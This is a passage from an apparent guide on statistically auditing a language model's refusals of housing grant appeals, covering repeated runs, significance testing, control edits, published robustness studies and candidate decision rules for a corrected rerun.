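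Suppose the office runs the request 20 times with each income and gets "not shown" 14 times on 2,900 euros and 8 times on 2,090. If the income made no difference, the 22 "not shown" answers would be split at random between the two groups of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, calculates the probability that a random split would be at least as uneven as 14 and 8, which is *p* ≈ 0.11. By the usual standard of 0.05, the office can't rule out that the difference is due to chance.

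If 100 runs on each income gave the same proportions, 70 refusals against 40, *p* would be below 0.0001, and the difference between the rates would very probably be between 17 and 43 percentage points. The office needs about 50 runs on each income for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the refusal rate from 70% to 40%, and about 400 for a drop from 55% to 45%. At October 2026 list prices for a long prompt, 200 runs on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about 40 dollars.

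A *p* of 0.11 doesn't show that the income was irrelevant. With 20 runs on each income, the test misses a true drop from 70% to 40% about two times in three. An office that treats "not significant" as "no effect" could therefore clear itself by doing only a few runs.

The office should fix the number of runs in advance so that staff can't stop when the result suits them. It should alternate runs with the two incomes within the same hour, because a hosted model's behaviour can change overnight. If it tests all 400 letters from the faulty import, it should use a stricter level than 0.05 for each letter. At 0.05, it should expect up to 20 false alarms even if the income made no difference to any letter.

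The office may also want to know whether the model's stated reasons changed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test for free text. The test turns each answer into a vector, then compares how similar the answers to the original request are to one another with how similar they are to the answers to the changed request. It then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. A high *p* means only that the test found no difference using the chosen measure of similarity.

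### Edits that should change nothing

Even if the model's answers differ clearly between the two incomes, that doesn't prove it took account of the applicant's income, because any change to the prompt may shift its answers. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a study of models that reason about law, tests them on pairs of edits, some that should change the outcome and some that should not. The housing office can likewise test the correction alongside edits that should not change the decision, such as writing the wrong income as "EUR 2,900.00", moving the income below the letter, or changing the figure to 2,910.

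Suppose these control edits give refusal rates between 66% and 73%, against 40% for the correct income. The model then seems to respond to the amount. If the control edits instead give rates anywhere from 38% to 80%, correcting the income has no more effect than changing the layout. The swapped digits may still literally have caused the refusal, since the model might well have granted with the right figure, but it might also have granted if a line had been moved. The finding was therefore unreliable on either income, and a person should read the letter.

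Published results conflict on how much such edits matter. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language models judged the quality of answers, and adding fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every text-generating model, including Claude Opus with reasoning turned on. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on decisions under fixed institutional rules and found that emotional stories had almost no effect when the rules made them irrelevant. In a further set of immigration cases, the stories shifted decisions by 0.8 percentage points, mostly in a single cluster of cases. Much of the gap is probably because a model judging quality has to decide for itself what counts, which written rules settle in advance. If the office never defined "hardship", applying the term is closer to judging quality.

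How a case is argued can also affect the decision. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models argue both sides of 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed, and had 20 model set-ups decide them. The most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive one between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on which model decided. Sides were assigned at random, so the merits of the cases can't explain this.

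An applicant who appeals will often send a new, better-written letter. If the office uses that letter in the corrected rerun, it can't tell whether the corrected income or the writing changed the finding. The rerun therefore needs the March letter word for word, and the new letter belongs in a fresh decision.

### From rates to one applicant

Repeated runs give the office two refusal rates, but it still has to either award the grant or refuse it. The table applies five possible rules for making that decision to the example, in which the model refuses 70% of the time on the wrong income and 40% on the right one.

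| The office grants if | Result in the example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| One corrected run returns "shown" | Grant in 60% of attempts | The result is a lottery, and staff can quietly draw again |
| Most corrected runs return "shown" | Grant in 83% of attempts with 21 runs, 98% with 101 | Nobody else's letter got repeated runs in March |
| Refusals fall by a statistically significant amount | Grant in about a third of attempts with 20 runs on each income, nearly always with 100 | The result depends on how many runs the office pays for |
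| The error more likely than not caused the refusal | Undecided, since the chance lies between 0.43 and 0.86 | Whoever has the burden of proof loses |
| Any of 20 corrected runs returns "shown" | Grant almost certain | A letter that the model accepts 5% of the time still passes in 64% of attempts |

The rule about significance is the weakest, because enough runs can make a trivial difference significant. If correcting the input lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 90%, enough runs will show that the effect is real, but the chance that the error caused any one refusal is at most 11%.

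The "more likely than not" rule resembles a test that courts have used. Tian and Pearl report that courts often required a harm to be more than twice as common among people exposed to its alleged cause, which ensures that the probability of causation exceeds 0.5. In the example, refusals are only 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 times as common with the wrong income, so the applicant would fail this test. But failing it doesn't show that the error was probably harmless, because the probability that it caused the refusal could be as high as 0.86. The "more likely than not" rule fits a claim for compensation, which depends on whether the error caused a loss. It is a poor way to decide whether the grant was due, since it could leave a refusal in place when the March system would usually have granted on the correct income.

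One argument for keeping the March luck is fairness. Applicants whose income the clerk typed correctly had a 60% chance of a grant. Applicants with the typing error had a 30% chance in March, and if the office reverses 43% of the refusals, as the Gumbel-max figure implies, their total chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 60%. On average, the error then neither hurts nor helps them. If the office instead gives everyone it refused a new run, their total chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, so people with a mistake in their file do better than people without one.

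We don't think this is a strong reason to refuse anyone. The argument assumes the applicant was entitled to the model's randomness, when a letter either shows hardship or doesn't. A 12-point advantage for people the office wronged also seems a minor drawback. But an office that reruns only the refusals will pay more grants than it would have without the error, and it should budget for that.

Oberst and Sontag used their method to pick out the patients whose treatment most deserved a doctor's second look, not to give verdicts. Repeated runs can similarly pick out the appeals that a person should review. We suggest that the office award the grant without further review if at least 45 of 50 corrected runs return "shown", and otherwise have a person decide, so that no one loses an appeal because of a rerun. The model may be consistently too generous, which could lead the office to award some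 grants wrongly, but this wouldn't harm the applicant. As with the standard for a matching replay, the office should choose its rule before it sends the first request.
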